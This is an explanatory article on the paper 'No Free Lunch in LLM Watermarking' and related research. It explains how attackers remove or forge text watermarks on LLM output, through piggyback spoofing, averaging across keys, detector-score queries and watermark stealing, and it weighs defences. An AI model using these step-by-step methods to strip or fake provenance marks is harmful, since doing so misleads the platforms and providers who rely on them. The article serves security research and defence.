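# "No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking": how robustness, multiple keys and public detectors expose text watermarks to forgery and removal

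## How text watermarks work and what the paper tested

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company puts into the output of its large language model (LLM) as the model writes, so that a detector can later test whether a passage came from that model. Schools, social media platforms and the companies themselves could use this test to trace machine-written essays, fake news or spam. The test is of little use if outsiders can remove the pattern from the model's text or add it to text the model never wrote. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders can do both by exploiting features that designers had recommended as improvements.

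"No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking" examines how attackers can exploit robustness, the use of several secret keys, and public detectors. A robust watermark remains detectable after someone edits the text, so an attacker can change a few words of a genuine answer to make it false or offensive, and a detector can still attribute it to the model. If a provider rotates several keys, an attacker can request the same continuation many times and average out the watermark pattern. With a public detector, an attacker can check, word by word, which choices raise or lower the score.

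Qi Pang, Shengyuan Hu, Wenting Zheng and Virginia Smith, all at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the paper. Pang posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 25 February 2024, and the group presented it that year at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, under the title *Attacking LLM Watermarks by Exploiting Their Strengths*. The paper then appeared under its new title at NeurIPS 2024, another major machine-learning conference.

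### How a key marks a text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. Often several tokens would work about equally well, and a watermark uses that freedom of choice.

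*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known scheme, called KGW after the initials of the paper's first three authors. Before sampling each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a pseudorandom function, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and samples as usual. Since the split depends on the preceding token, the same word can be green in one place and red in another. Pang and colleagues made half the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5) and set δ to 2.

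A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's weight by e², or about 7.4. If two tokens, one green and one red, are equally likely, the bonus raises the green one's chance from 50% to 88%. It has much less effect where the context leaves little choice. If "Obama" has a 99% chance of following "Barack" and is red, its chance falls only to 93%, even when every alternative is green. The watermark is therefore much weaker in predictable text than in free prose. The texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed were typically ones in which the model reproduced memorised material.

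Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector rebuilds the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and computes a z-score:

z = (g − γl) / √(γ(1 − γ)l)

Here g is the number of green tokens, l is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. A text would contain γl green tokens on average by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is how many standard deviations g is above that average.

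If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text would contain 100 green tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A text with 135 green tokens has a z-score of 35/7.07 = 4.95. The usual threshold is z = 4, or about 128 green tokens, so the detector reports a watermark. Text written without knowledge of the key should exceed this threshold only about 3 times in 100,000. With the same settings and length, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted an average of 159.5 green tokens in watermarked texts and detected 98.4% of them.

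Kirchenbauer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, and much later work builds on their scheme. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a production model, still includes a statistical test for red and green lists.

### Unigram and Exp

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, simplified KGW by using one green list throughout. Their scheme, Unigram, uses the same bonus and z-score, but the key alone determines the list. This makes the watermark harder to remove by editing. In KGW, replacing a token can turn that token red and also change the list for the next one, so a single edit can remove two green tokens. In Unigram it can remove only one, and Zhao and colleagues proved that their scheme withstands twice as many edits. They acknowledged that a fixed list is easier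 to learn than a changing one, since anyone who collects enough of the model's text may notice which words it favours. They argued for accepting that risk and suggested replacing the list occasionally.

Exp, introduced in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023), chooses tokens using a secret sequence of keys instead of green lists and bonuses. Pang and colleagues used 256 keys in their experiments. Each key holds a random number between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. For each new text, the software starts at a random point in the sequence and moves on by one key per token. At each step it raises every token's random number to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and outputs the token with the highest result.

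Say the model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, and the current key holds 0.5 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". Then 0.5^(1/0.7) is about 0.37 and 0.8^(1/0.3) is about 0.48, so the output is "dog", which has the larger value. Over all possible keys, "cat" is chosen exactly 70% of the time. To detect the watermark, a program aligns the text with the key sequence, allowing for inserted and deleted words, and checks whether the chosen tokens have unusually high random numbers. It returns a p-value, the probability that text unrelated to the keys would match them at least as well, so for Exp a low value suggests a watermark.

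Kuditipudi and colleagues call such a scheme distortion-free; the more general word is unbiased. A watermark is unbiased if its output, averaged over all keys, follows the probabilities of the model without a watermark:

E[M_wm(x, sk)] ≈ M_orig(x)

In this formula, x is the text so far, sk is the secret key, M_wm and M_orig are the next-token probabilities with and without the watermark, and E is the average over keys. Any single key still makes particular tokens more likely in particular places, which is how the watermark can be detected, but these shifts cancel out when averaged over keys. Pang and colleagues count KGW and Unigram as nearly unbiased, with a slight shift remaining after averaging. The shift under a single key can be obvious to a user who only ever sees text generated with that key. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that it showed clearly in answers to "Give me a list of 20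 movies."

Exp's guarantee holds exactly for a single text, but it holds across many texts only if the software doesn't reuse parts of the key sequence. A sequence of 256 keys has 256 starting points, so one prompt can produce at most 256 different texts.

### Removal, spoofing and stealing

Removal means using a watermarked model to get good text that the detector does not flag. A student or journalist might do this to claim the work as their own, and a dishonest company might do it to resell a competitor's model. In spoofing, an attacker forges a model's watermark on text the model did not write. Pang and colleagues give the examples of an attacker who posts fake news and blames a provider's model for it, and one who slips malicious code bearing a provider's watermark into public software. In piggyback spoofing, the attacker only makes small harmful or false edits to text that already carries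 the watermark.

An attacker can also try to infer the secret pattern from many samples of watermarked text, an attack known as watermark stealing. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated this attack in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. They collected 30,000 responses from a watermarked model and compared how often each token followed a given context in those responses and in ordinary text. A token that was much more common in the watermarked responses was probably green in that context. The attacker can then use a different model to forge the watermark, by giving probable green tokens a bonus when generating text, or to remove it, by penalizing those tokens when paraphrasing watermarked text.

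The 30,000 queries cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices of the time, and Jovanović and colleagues put the general cost of an attack at under $50. Forgery and removal each succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Earlier researchers had thought the main target safe. It was a tougher variant of KGW that uses the three preceding tokens. With only 1,000 queries, about 40% of the forgeries still worked.

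### Why designers wanted these features

The case for robustness is the easiest to see, because if swapping a few synonyms destroyed the watermark, the detector would catch only careless users. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted removal to require changes to "a significant fraction of the generated tokens", and Zhao and colleagues called robustness "the single most important feature of a watermarking scheme in practice". Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted evading the detector to take as much effort as producing the text without the watermarked model.

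Using several keys helps defend a watermark against stealing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw early on that an attacker could work out the lists by tabulating which tokens tend to follow which, and they expected that even five keys would make a weak watermark "exponentially harder to break". But extra keys can make detection less accurate. If the software picks one of five keys at random for every token, and the detector accepts a match with any of them, about 97% of the tokens in human text will count as green. They therefore suggested changing keys only every 100 to 200 tokens. Ideally, they added, the provider would balance the lists so that word sequences appeared at exactly their natural frequencies. That hides the pattern from a thief, but it also lets anyone who gathers enough samples estimate the unmarked model's frequencies, and Pang and colleagues based their removal attack on this.

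In the first version, Pang and colleagues called this second feature "quality preservation", because unbiased output also reads like the original model's. The NeurIPS version makes a sharper argument by focusing on the number of keys and comparing how much multiple keys help prevent stealing with how much easier they make removal. Jovanović and colleagues had already proposed using several keys as a possible defence against their own attack, but warned that false positives might rise.

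Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted third parties such as social media platforms to be able to check text for watermarks themselves. They also described a private mode, in which the provider keeps the key and checks text that outsiders submit through a detection API. They warned that a provider who opened this API to the public would have to watch for users submitting many slight variants of the same passage. In *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, his plain-language summary of the work, Pang (2024) still described it as an open question whether the public should have access to detectors.

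### What the attackers can do, and the test bed

The attackers in Pang and colleagues' paper don't know the secret key. In piggyback spoofing, the attacker queries the watermarked model once and edits the answer. To remove a watermark that uses several keys, the attacker must sample the next token repeatedly at each position, under different keys, so the number of queries grows with the text's length.

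It also grows with length in the attacks on public detectors, where the attacker submits candidate wordings and sees the score for each. These attacks assume that the detector returns its z-score or p-value, not just a yes or no. For removal, the attacker also needs the watermarked model to list its five most likely next tokens with their probabilities, an option that OpenAI's API offered. For forgery, the attacker can instead use any small model on their own computer.

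These requirements are fairly modest. Pang and colleagues note that an earlier spoofing attack on KGW took a million queries. The first version of their paper allowed even the piggyback attacker more queries for longer texts, so their claim about that attack is stronger in the final version.

The researchers ran the attacks on two Meta models, OPT-1.3B (2022) and Llama-2-7B (2023), which have 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The prompts were 500 items from OpenGen, an open-ended text generation dataset. The models wrote up to 200 new tokens for KGW and Unigram but only 70 for Exp, because its detector is slow. The detection threshold for KGW and Unigram was z = 4 with a single key, and was reset for tests with several keys to keep false positives below 1 in 1,000. Exp had a much looser threshold, a p-value of 0.05, which would flag one in twenty unwatermarked texts as watermarked. This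 makes forgery easier and removal harder, so the success rates for Exp are not directly comparable with the others. To check that the attacked text still read well, the researchers measured its perplexity, or how unpredictable it was to GPT-3. Lower values suggest more fluent text.

Both models are small and old. The attacks exploit the watermark's arithmetic, which is the same in a model of any size, so there is little reason to think a larger model would stop them. The exact success rates may differ, though, because they depend on how much freedom the model has in choosing its words. Kuditipudi and colleagues ran into this with Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions. When they watermarked its responses with Exp, only about a quarter were detectable at a p-value of 0.01, with a median length of around 100 tokens. In a chat assistant, removal would probably be easier than in Pang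 and colleagues' tests, and a piggyback attacker could make fewer edits before the watermark dropped below the detection threshold.

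## Robustness: should a watermark survive editing?

Designers want a watermark to survive editing, since otherwise people could remove it by changing a few words. Pang and colleagues define a watermark as robust up to ε edits if, whenever the detector flags a text, it also flags every text within ε insertions, deletions or substitutions of it, except with some small probability. The definition limits the number of edits but not how they change the text's meaning, and the attack on robustness relies on this.

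In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much editing existing schemes withstand. They set each detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts by mistake and measured how many watermarked texts it caught. The table shows their results for KGW, Unigram, Exp and SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that was the first text watermark in large-scale public use.

| Share of watermarked texts detected | KGW | Unigram | Exp | SynthID-Text |
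|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 89% | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| Typing errors | 22% | 93% | 98% | 32% |
| Paraphrase by a model (40% setting) | 49% | 88% | 74% | 50% |
| Translation into French and back | 22% | 92% | 98% | 23% |

KGW and SynthID-Text do worse because their patterns depend on the preceding words, but detection rates vary a lot with the set-up. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also translated texts into French and back, using smaller models and a different translation program, and still detected 76% to 91% of KGW texts and 94% to 96% of SynthID-Text ones.

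Robustness also has a limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proves that no watermark can survive unlimited rewriting by an attacker who can tell whether each new version is still good.

### Piggyback spoofing

A piggyback attacker asks the watermarked model for a passage that could be worded in many ways, since the watermark is strongest in such text, and then edits the answer.

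In Pang and colleagues' main example, Llama-2-7B with the KGW watermark continued the prompt "Alan Turing was born in" with a short biography that called Turing a British scientist and gave the years of his birth and death as 1912 and 1954. The text had a z-score of 5.98, above the detection threshold of 4. The z-score stayed at 5.98 after the attacker changed the years to 1950 and 1994 and the age at death from 41 to 43, made Turing American, and replaced chemistry with musicology.

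A small edit usually lowers the detection score a little. Changing Usain Bolt's eight Olympic gold medals to three lowered it from 6.15 to 5.58. In a passage about the Ford company's first commercial plane, the attacker changed "flew" to "never flew", and the score fell from 6.01 to 5.03. Both texts still easily passed as watermarked.

### How much an attacker can add

Pang and colleagues worked out how many tokens an attacker can insert into a Unigram text before the watermark drops below the threshold. Take a text of l tokens, of which g are green, with a z-score of z. The attacker doesn't know the key, so on average a share γ of the s inserted tokens will be green. The expected green count rises to g + γs, and the count expected by chance rises to γ(l + s). The difference between them is still g − γl, so only the denominator of the z-score grows:

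E(z′) = (g − γl) / √(γ(1 − γ)(l + s)) = z√(l/(l + s))

This expected score stays at or above the threshold T as long as

s/l ≤ (z² − T²)/T²

The earlier example had 200 tokens, 135 of them green, and a z-score of 4.95. With T = 4, the right-hand side is (24.5 − 16)/16, or about 0.53, so the attacker can add about 106 tokens. More than a third of the finished text would then be the attacker's. The number of tokens the attacker can add grows with the square of z. A 200-token text with 159.5 green tokens, the average that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in their KGW texts, has a z-score of 8.4. Under Unigram, the attacker could add about 685 tokens to such a text.

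The bound applies to the expected score, so if an attacker inserts the maximum number of tokens, the text has only a roughly even chance of staying above the threshold. With 50 insertions instead of 106, the example text would stay above it about 84% of the time, if each inserted token is independently green or red. Pang and colleagues checked the bound by measuring how many tokens they could insert into Unigram texts, and 85.78% of the results agreed with it.

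Insertions do more damage in KGW, because each inserted token also changes the green list for the token after it. In the example, 67.5% of the original tokens are green, but a token with a new list is green only half the time. If the attacker scatters single tokens through the text, the expected score falls to 4 after about 27 insertions. If the attacker inserts them as one block, only one original token gets a new list, and the limit is again close to 106.

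### The two experiments

To find the practical limit, Pang and colleagues inserted tokens from a list of 200 toxic ones at random positions for as long as the detector still flagged the text as watermarked. With all three schemes, the median text could take toxic tokens equal to more than 20% of its original length, or more than 40 in a 200-token text. OpenAI's moderation model, which detects content that breaks the company's usage policies, gave the altered texts median confidence scores above 0.8, compared with an average of about 0.01 for the originals.

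Abuse scattered at random through a paragraph would fool few readers, so this experiment mainly shows how much an attacker can add without losing the watermark. In the other experiment, which is closer to a real forgery, Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each text so that it became inaccurate or said the opposite. GPT-4 sometimes exceeded the limit. In a passage on early computers, for example, it changed two numbers and turned "faster" into "slower". With KGW on Llama-2-7B, 94.17% of the edited texts stayed above the detection threshold. The researchers read 100 of the edited texts and judged 92 to be fluent and false.

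"No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking" reports an overall success rate above 90%, which may be slightly high. A forgery has to pass the detector and also be fluent and false. If the 100 texts were a sample of all the edited ones, and the two conditions are independent, about 87% would meet both. That is still a very high rate for an attack that needs one query and one instruction to another model.

### Does this break the watermark?

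One could reply that the watermark worked as intended, since the model wrote nearly all of the false Turing biography and the z-score reflects that. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) raise a version of this objection in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*. People often mix their own words with a model's, and designers want watermarks to survive that, so the line between editing and spoofing is hard to draw. They also note that a piggyback attacker can't get text on subjects the model refuses to discuss and has to query the model again for every forgery. *RLSpoofer* (2026), which proposes a way to test watermarks against spoofing, also describes the attack as giving little control over meaning.

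The objection is right about the statistics but wrong to conclude that a statement came from the model because the model wrote most of the words. Detection can succeed even when the model wrote only a small part of a text. When Liang and colleagues mixed a single watermarked passage into human writing, so that it made up a tenth of the text, the detector flagged the text 86% of the time for Unigram and 87% for Exp, but 4% for SynthID-Text and never for KGW. If a platform reports "watermark found" without explaining that the model may have written only part of the text, readers may blame the provider for all of it. The provider then has to show that someone changed the text, and a robust watermark can't help with that.

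Pang and colleagues changed their advice on robustness. In the first version of their paper, Guideline 1 was that robust watermarks "may need to compromise on robustness". In the final version, they call such watermarks "not suitable as proof of content authenticity alone" and suggest adding a fragile watermark based on digital signatures.

The later advice is better. Reducing robustness enough to stop one-word forgeries would mean that a one-word change destroys the watermark, so anyone could remove it. A moderate reduction achieves little. In its own tests, the group made KGW less robust by having each green list depend on four preceding tokens instead of one. They could then insert fewer toxic tokens, but GPT-4's small factual edits worked about as well as before.

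### What signatures fix and what they lose

A digital signature is a cryptographic tag that a provider makes with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the signed text changes at all, the check fails, so nobody could edit a signed biography of Turing to call him American and keep the signature valid. But a single edit is also enough to remove the signature, and after a failed check, a reader can't tell whether a person wrote the text or someone edited a model's answer.

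*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a signature in a text's wording. The software generates possible continuations of the text and rejects those that don't encode the right part of the signature. Error correction helps it handle passages with little choice of words. Anyone can run the detector because it contains no secret, and the group proved that outsiders can't forge the watermark.

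Fitting a signature into ordinary prose is difficult. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains that the scheme's proofs assume a minimum amount of randomness in every block of text. But predictable text may not contain that much. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), later work by Fairoze's group showed that a watermark can in principle be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable at once, but that building one is not practical with current methods for embedding information in text.

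Bileve, a 2024 scheme by Zhou and colleagues, comes close to following Guideline 1. It combines a statistical watermark, which shows where the text came from, with a signature that shows whether anyone has changed it. When Feng and colleagues ran the published code, the signature check failed on 91.1% of texts that nobody had edited. Bileve signs the model's sequence of tokens, but readers receive only text, which a program may split into different tokens. When the researchers checked the stored tokens instead, every text passed.

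Bileve had other drawbacks. The signature covered only the first 44 tokens, and encoding it took the next 512. Perplexity rose to 62.2, about six times that of Feng and colleagues' own scheme, and checking one text took 144 seconds.

### Two watermarks in one text

Feng and colleagues' scheme, Cocktail, uses a second watermark instead of the signature. Every token carries both a robust and a fragile signal, each with its own key. The robust green list depends on the preceding token, much as in KGW. The fragile one depends on all the preceding text, so changing one word scrambles the fragile signal from there on. The software first standardises spacing, capital letters and look-alike characters so that harmless differences don't scramble it too.

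The detector computes a z-score for each signal. If both are high, it reports the text as intact. If the robust score is high and the fragile one low, it reports tampering. If the robust score is low, it reports no watermark. The detector should report tampering for the false Turing biography, because the attacker changed its opening words.

The researchers tested Cocktail on two small models by reversing the sentiment of texts or replacing 5% to 10% of their tokens. It flagged 89.5% to 100% of the altered texts and wrongly flagged 1% of intact ones. The researchers also tried to spot the altered texts from the single score that older watermarks provide, and never caught more than 23.1%. With SynthID-Text they caught only 3.3% to 13.0%, so its score is little help in telling whether someone has changed the text. After paraphrasing, Cocktail could still attribute 79% to 92% of texts to the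 model, roughly the same as the older schemes.

The designers ran these tests themselves, and they acknowledge that a change near the end of a text leaves most of the fragile signal intact, so a forger could put a false claim in the last sentence. Detection also requires the secret keys, so outsiders can't check a text without the provider's help. *DualGuard* (2025) describes another scheme with two watermark signals, also meant to detect piggyback spoofing and trace where the text came from.

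Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, kept signatures but designed them to accept any text close to one the provider signed and reject text far from every signed text. That alone wouldn't stop piggyback spoofing, since the false biography is very close to the real one, so their detector also recovers the original passage. A reader who tested the false biography would get back the version with 1912, 1954 and "British", and could judge the changes. The guarantees cover only substitutions, so they don't apply if someone inserts "never" before "flew".

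A watermark could instead depend on the meaning of the text, so that it survives a paraphrase but not a reversal of meaning. Existing versions use language models that turn a sentence into a numerical summary of its meaning, but *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) notes that these summaries often miss large changes in meaning caused by small changes in wording. Feng and colleagues' results support this: the meaning-based scheme they tested caught at most 10.7% of altered texts, and often none. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trains the model that produces the summaries so that they change when an edit distorts the meaning and stay similar when it doesn't.

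### Can a provider spot forgeries afterwards?

Robustness also helps attackers who steal the watermark pattern and then write whatever they like with it. A green list that depends on only one or two preceding tokens survives editing better, but an attacker also needs fewer samples to learn it. In a related attack, the attacker trains a second model on the watermarked model's output until the second model reproduces the watermark by itself. *DITTO* (2025) presents one such attack.

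Gloaguen and colleagues found that such forgeries leave traces. A forger has to guess which tokens are green in word sequences that did not appear in the stolen samples, so forged text tends to have more green tokens in common word sequences than in rare ones. To test a suspicious text, the provider measures how strongly green tokens correlate with common sequences. It then has its own model write a new continuation from the text's first 25 tokens, repeats the measurement on that continuation, and compares the two results.

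With 3,000 tokens of forged text, the test detected more than 90% of forgeries in every setting, at a false alarm rate of 1%. With 500 tokens it detected between 16% and 62%, so it works better on a series of posts from one source than on a single post. The researchers expect that a forger who keeps learning the lists while writing might not leave these traces.

The test is unlikely to catch piggyback spoofing. Gloaguen and colleagues wanted to avoid accusing people who had honestly edited a model's answer, so they tried the test on watermarked texts with human writing inserted. Even when human writing made up 20% of a 500-token text, the test raised no more false alarms than it should. They didn't try it on piggyback forgeries, but GPT-4's edits changed far less than 20% of the text, so the test would very probably pass them as genuine.

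## Many keys and public detectors: what repeated queries reveal

Switching between keys makes a watermark harder to steal, because a token that is green under one key is often red under the next. But switching also makes it easier to get text without a watermark.

### Averaging the watermark away

Pang and colleagues' removal attack builds a text one token at a time. The attacker sends the same prompt several times, counts how often each token comes next, and draws one at random in proportion to the counts. The attacker then adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process. To do this with a chat assistant, the attacker can instruct it to continue an unfinished sentence.

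The more keys the provider uses, the less any one of them shows in the attacker's text. Suppose the unmarked model gives two tokens equal probability, and a particular key makes one green and the other red. With δ = 2, that key raises the green token's chance to 88%. Other keys are equally likely to favour either token, so under them the same token's chance averages 50%. Its average chance is therefore about 63% if the provider uses three keys, and about 55% with seven.

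Theorem 2 in the paper gives a lower bound on how often the most frequent token in the samples is the one the unmarked model ranks first. It covers KGW and Unigram and assumes greedy sampling, in which the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. For n samples under different keys, the probability is at least

1 − Σₖ C(n, k) γᵏ(1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ p(k), with k running from 0 to n/2, rounded down

p(k) = 1 − [Σₘ C(n − k, m) γᵐ(1 − γ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ᵐ]ᶜ, with m running from 0 to k − 1

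Here k is the number of keys under which the model's first choice is green, and c is the number of rivals that the bonus can lift above it. The term p(k) is the chance that at least one rival ties or beats the first choice.

With 13 samples, half the vocabulary green and three rivals, the bound is 0.71. The first choice always wins when it is green, because no rival gets a larger bonus. Half the time it is green under at least seven of the 13 keys, which gives it a majority. If it is green under only six, a rival must be green under at least six of the other seven to tie, and each rival has only a 6% chance of that. Cases without a majority add the remaining 0.21.

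Real services usually draw tokens at random, and Pang and colleagues found no tight bound for KGW and Unigram in that case. Exp is simpler because it is unbiased. If "cat" has a probability of 70%, it will appear in more than half of 13 samples about 94% of the time.

"No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking" measured both sides of the trade-off with KGW on Llama-2-7B. To test stealing, the researchers ran Jovanović and colleagues' attack on 2.2 million tokens of the model's output and counted the successful forgeries. The detector tried every key and reported the highest score.

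| Number of keys | Forgery after stealing succeeds | Removal by repeated sampling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | – |
| 3 | 13% | 36.2% |
| More than 7 | almost never | over 97% |

With one key, the attacker has nothing to average, so the removal attack doesn't apply. Extra keys also made the attacker's text more fluent, and with seven keys its perplexity was about the same as that of unwatermarked text. For Exp, 13 samples per token were enough to remove the watermark.

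### From fewer keys to fewer queries

In the first version of their paper, Pang and colleagues advised providers in Guideline 2 to use fewer keys, and suggested in the discussion using no more than three. In the final version, three is still the best number in their tests, but they no longer treat it as a solution because both attacks succeed too often. Guideline 2 now describes the trade-off and recommends "limiting users' query rates" to defend against both attacks. They also suggest looking for unusual behaviour and verifying users' identities.

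Query limits affect the two attackers differently because only removal requires new queries for each text. At seven samples per token, removing the watermark from a 200-token text takes 1,400 queries. Jovanović and colleagues used 30,000 queries to learn a pattern that works for any number of forgeries, so a patient thief can spread the queries out to stay under a daily limit, unless the provider retires old keys. The group tested query limits only against stealing. With three keys, success fell sharply when the thief had fewer tokens to learn from.

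### Can one user get samples under different keys?

The removal attack works only if repeated requests return text made with different keys. The paper's first version includes this condition in its description of the attack. The final version describes the attacker as simply repeating a prompt, and gives the condition in the experimental set-up. A provider that picks a key at random for each request meets this condition. If a provider instead gave each account one permanent key, repeated sampling from one account would only reproduce the watermark.

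Giving each account its own key has drawbacks. Everything an account receives would share one pattern, so an attacker would face a single-key watermark, the kind that the stealing attack beat 91% of the time. The detector would also have to try every account's key. With a million accounts, keeping false alarms at 1 in 1,000 would require a z-score threshold of about 6, compared with 3.1 for one key. An attacker with several accounts could still average across them, which is one reason to verify identities.

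The provider could instead derive the key from the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same key. An attacker could probably get around this by rewording the prompt slightly each time, since the model's next-word probabilities would barely change.

Using a single key does not prevent removal either. *De-mark* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works without a detector on watermarks with one fixed key. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two words. Without a watermark, each should come up about half the time. With one, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is on average δ, the size of the watermark's bonus, if one word is green and the other red, and zero if both have the same colour. By comparing many pairs, the attacker learns the green and red lists and the size of the bonus, and can then subtract the bonus from the model's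 probabilities. A provider can block this removal step by withholding the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens, but Chen and colleagues designed the earlier step, which learns the lists and the bonus, to work without them.

### Is Exp safe from stealing?

Pang and colleagues state that stealing doesn't work on Exp because it uses so many keys, and that it can't work on any strictly unbiased watermark. Reynolds, He and colleagues (2025) challenge the broader claim in *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*. They attacked another scheme that Kuditipudi and colleagues had proposed alongside Exp. This scheme arranges the vocabulary in a secret order along the line from 0 to 1, giving each token a stretch equal in length to its probability. Each key is a number between 0 and 1, and the software outputs the token whose stretch contains that number.

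The attacker first asks the model to choose between two equally likely tokens. The answer shows which token comes first in the secret order, or in its exact reverse, which is just as useful. By making many such comparisons, the attacker can sort the vocabulary. After that, every token the model writes narrows the range of possible values for a key. If "cat" covers 0 to 0.7 and "dog" covers 0.7 to 1, an output of "dog" means the key is above 0.7.

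Reynolds and colleagues forged 100 texts of 50 tokens on each of four models. Even when the attacker knew only half of the secret order, the median p-value was 0.0001, far below the detection threshold of 0.05. The number of queries needed is less clear. They mention tens of thousands for a full reconstruction, but sorting a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 700,000 comparisons.

The attack depends on the software using the same keys in the same places every time. Exp's random starting point would make the answer to each two-token question random, so the sorting step, as described, would fail. The result therefore shows that being unbiased doesn't by itself protect a watermark if the provider reuses keys predictably, but it doesn't show that Exp can be stolen.

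### Random keys against forgers

In a later paper, *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) pick one of several keys at random for each response. Their detector accepts a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one key. A thief who learns from samples watermarked with different keys tends to produce text that matches several keys at once, which the detector treats as a sign of forgery.

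With four keys, this defence cut the success rate of harmful forgeries from 64–87% to 15–26%. Against attackers who trained a model to imitate the watermark, the rate fell from 74% or more to 1–6%. The detector missed 3% of genuine texts. Aremu and colleagues also proved that with r keys, an attacker succeeds at most (1 − 1/r)^(r−1) of the time, or 42% for four keys, however many samples the attacker collects. The proof assumes that each key is equally likely to match a forgery and that the matches are independent. The bound doesn't hold for an attacker who can sort the samples by key. When the researchers told the attacker which key had produced each training sample, forgery succeeded up to 65% of the time. Attackers who grouped unlabelled samples themselves reached 62% against Unigram.

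Aremu and colleagues' results also suggest that the 13% Pang and colleagues reported for three keys is too reassuring. When Aremu and colleagues' detector accepted a match with any key, as Pang and colleagues' did, about 60% of forgeries still passed with three keys. Aremu and colleagues used a stronger watermark and gave the thief 10,000 responses of up to 800 tokens each, several times as much text as Pang and colleagues did. The protection from extra keys alone therefore seems to depend heavily on how much text the thief can collect.

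Using a fresh random key for every response also enables the averaging attack. Aremu and colleagues tested removal only by paraphrasing. Going by Pang and colleagues' table, repeated sampling with four keys would probably remove the watermark more than a third of the time. A provider that cares mainly about false attribution might accept that, but a school trying to catch machine-written essays would not.

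### What a detector's score gives away

The other dispute is whether outsiders should be able to query the detector. The detector's score helps honest users judge how strong the evidence is, but an attacker can also use it to choose words.

Pang and colleagues' attacker removes the watermark by choosing among the model's five most likely tokens at each step and favouring those that lower the detector's score. If half the vocabulary is green, at least one of the five will be red 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). To forge the watermark, the attacker takes three candidate tokens from their own model and keeps the one with the highest score. At least one of the three will be green 87.5% of the time, so a 200-token text would have about 175 green tokens and a z-score of 10.6, far more than the forger needs.

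| Llama-2-7B | Removal succeeds | Queries per token | Forgery succeeds | Queries per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 100% | 2.42 | 98% | 2.95 |
| Unigram | 96% | 2.66 | 98% | 2.96 |
| Exp | 96% | 1.55 | 85% | 2.89 |

Removal lowered the median z-score for KGW to 1.43 and left perplexity almost unchanged, at 6.17 compared with 6.28. On OPT-1.3B, success rates ranged from 77% to 100%. A 200-token text takes at most about 600 detector queries, less than half the number needed to average over seven samples per token.

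### Adding noise to the score

Pang and colleagues' defence comes from differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether one person's record is in the data. Here the noise hides the effect of one token. In KGW, one replacement affects the colour of at most two tokens, so the z-score moves by at most

Δ = (h + 1)/√(γ(1 − γ)l)

where h is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. With h = 1, half the vocabulary green and 200 tokens, Δ is 2/√50, or 0.28. The group chose a noise setting of σ = 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ times Δ, that is about 1.13, four times the largest effect a single token can have. A typical watermarked text scores so far above the threshold that the noise seldom changes the verdict.

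If the detector added fresh noise to every query, an attacker could submit the same text repeatedly and average the scores. Averaging 20 scores would shrink the noise to about 0.25, less than the effect of one token. Pang and colleagues tested this attack in the first version of their paper, and with 20 times as many queries, forgery again succeeded about half the time. In the final version, a secret key and the submitted text together determine the noise, so the same text always gets the same score.

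With KGW on Llama-2-7B, adding noise to the detector's scores reduced successful forgeries from 98% to 0%, while detection accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. In the other combinations of scheme and model, forgery succeeded around 20% of the time or less. But accuracy is a poor guide to false alarms. Noise of 1.13 would raise the share of human texts scoring above 4 from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 1,000. To reverse that increase, the provider would have to raise the threshold to about 6, which would cause the detector to miss more watermarked texts.

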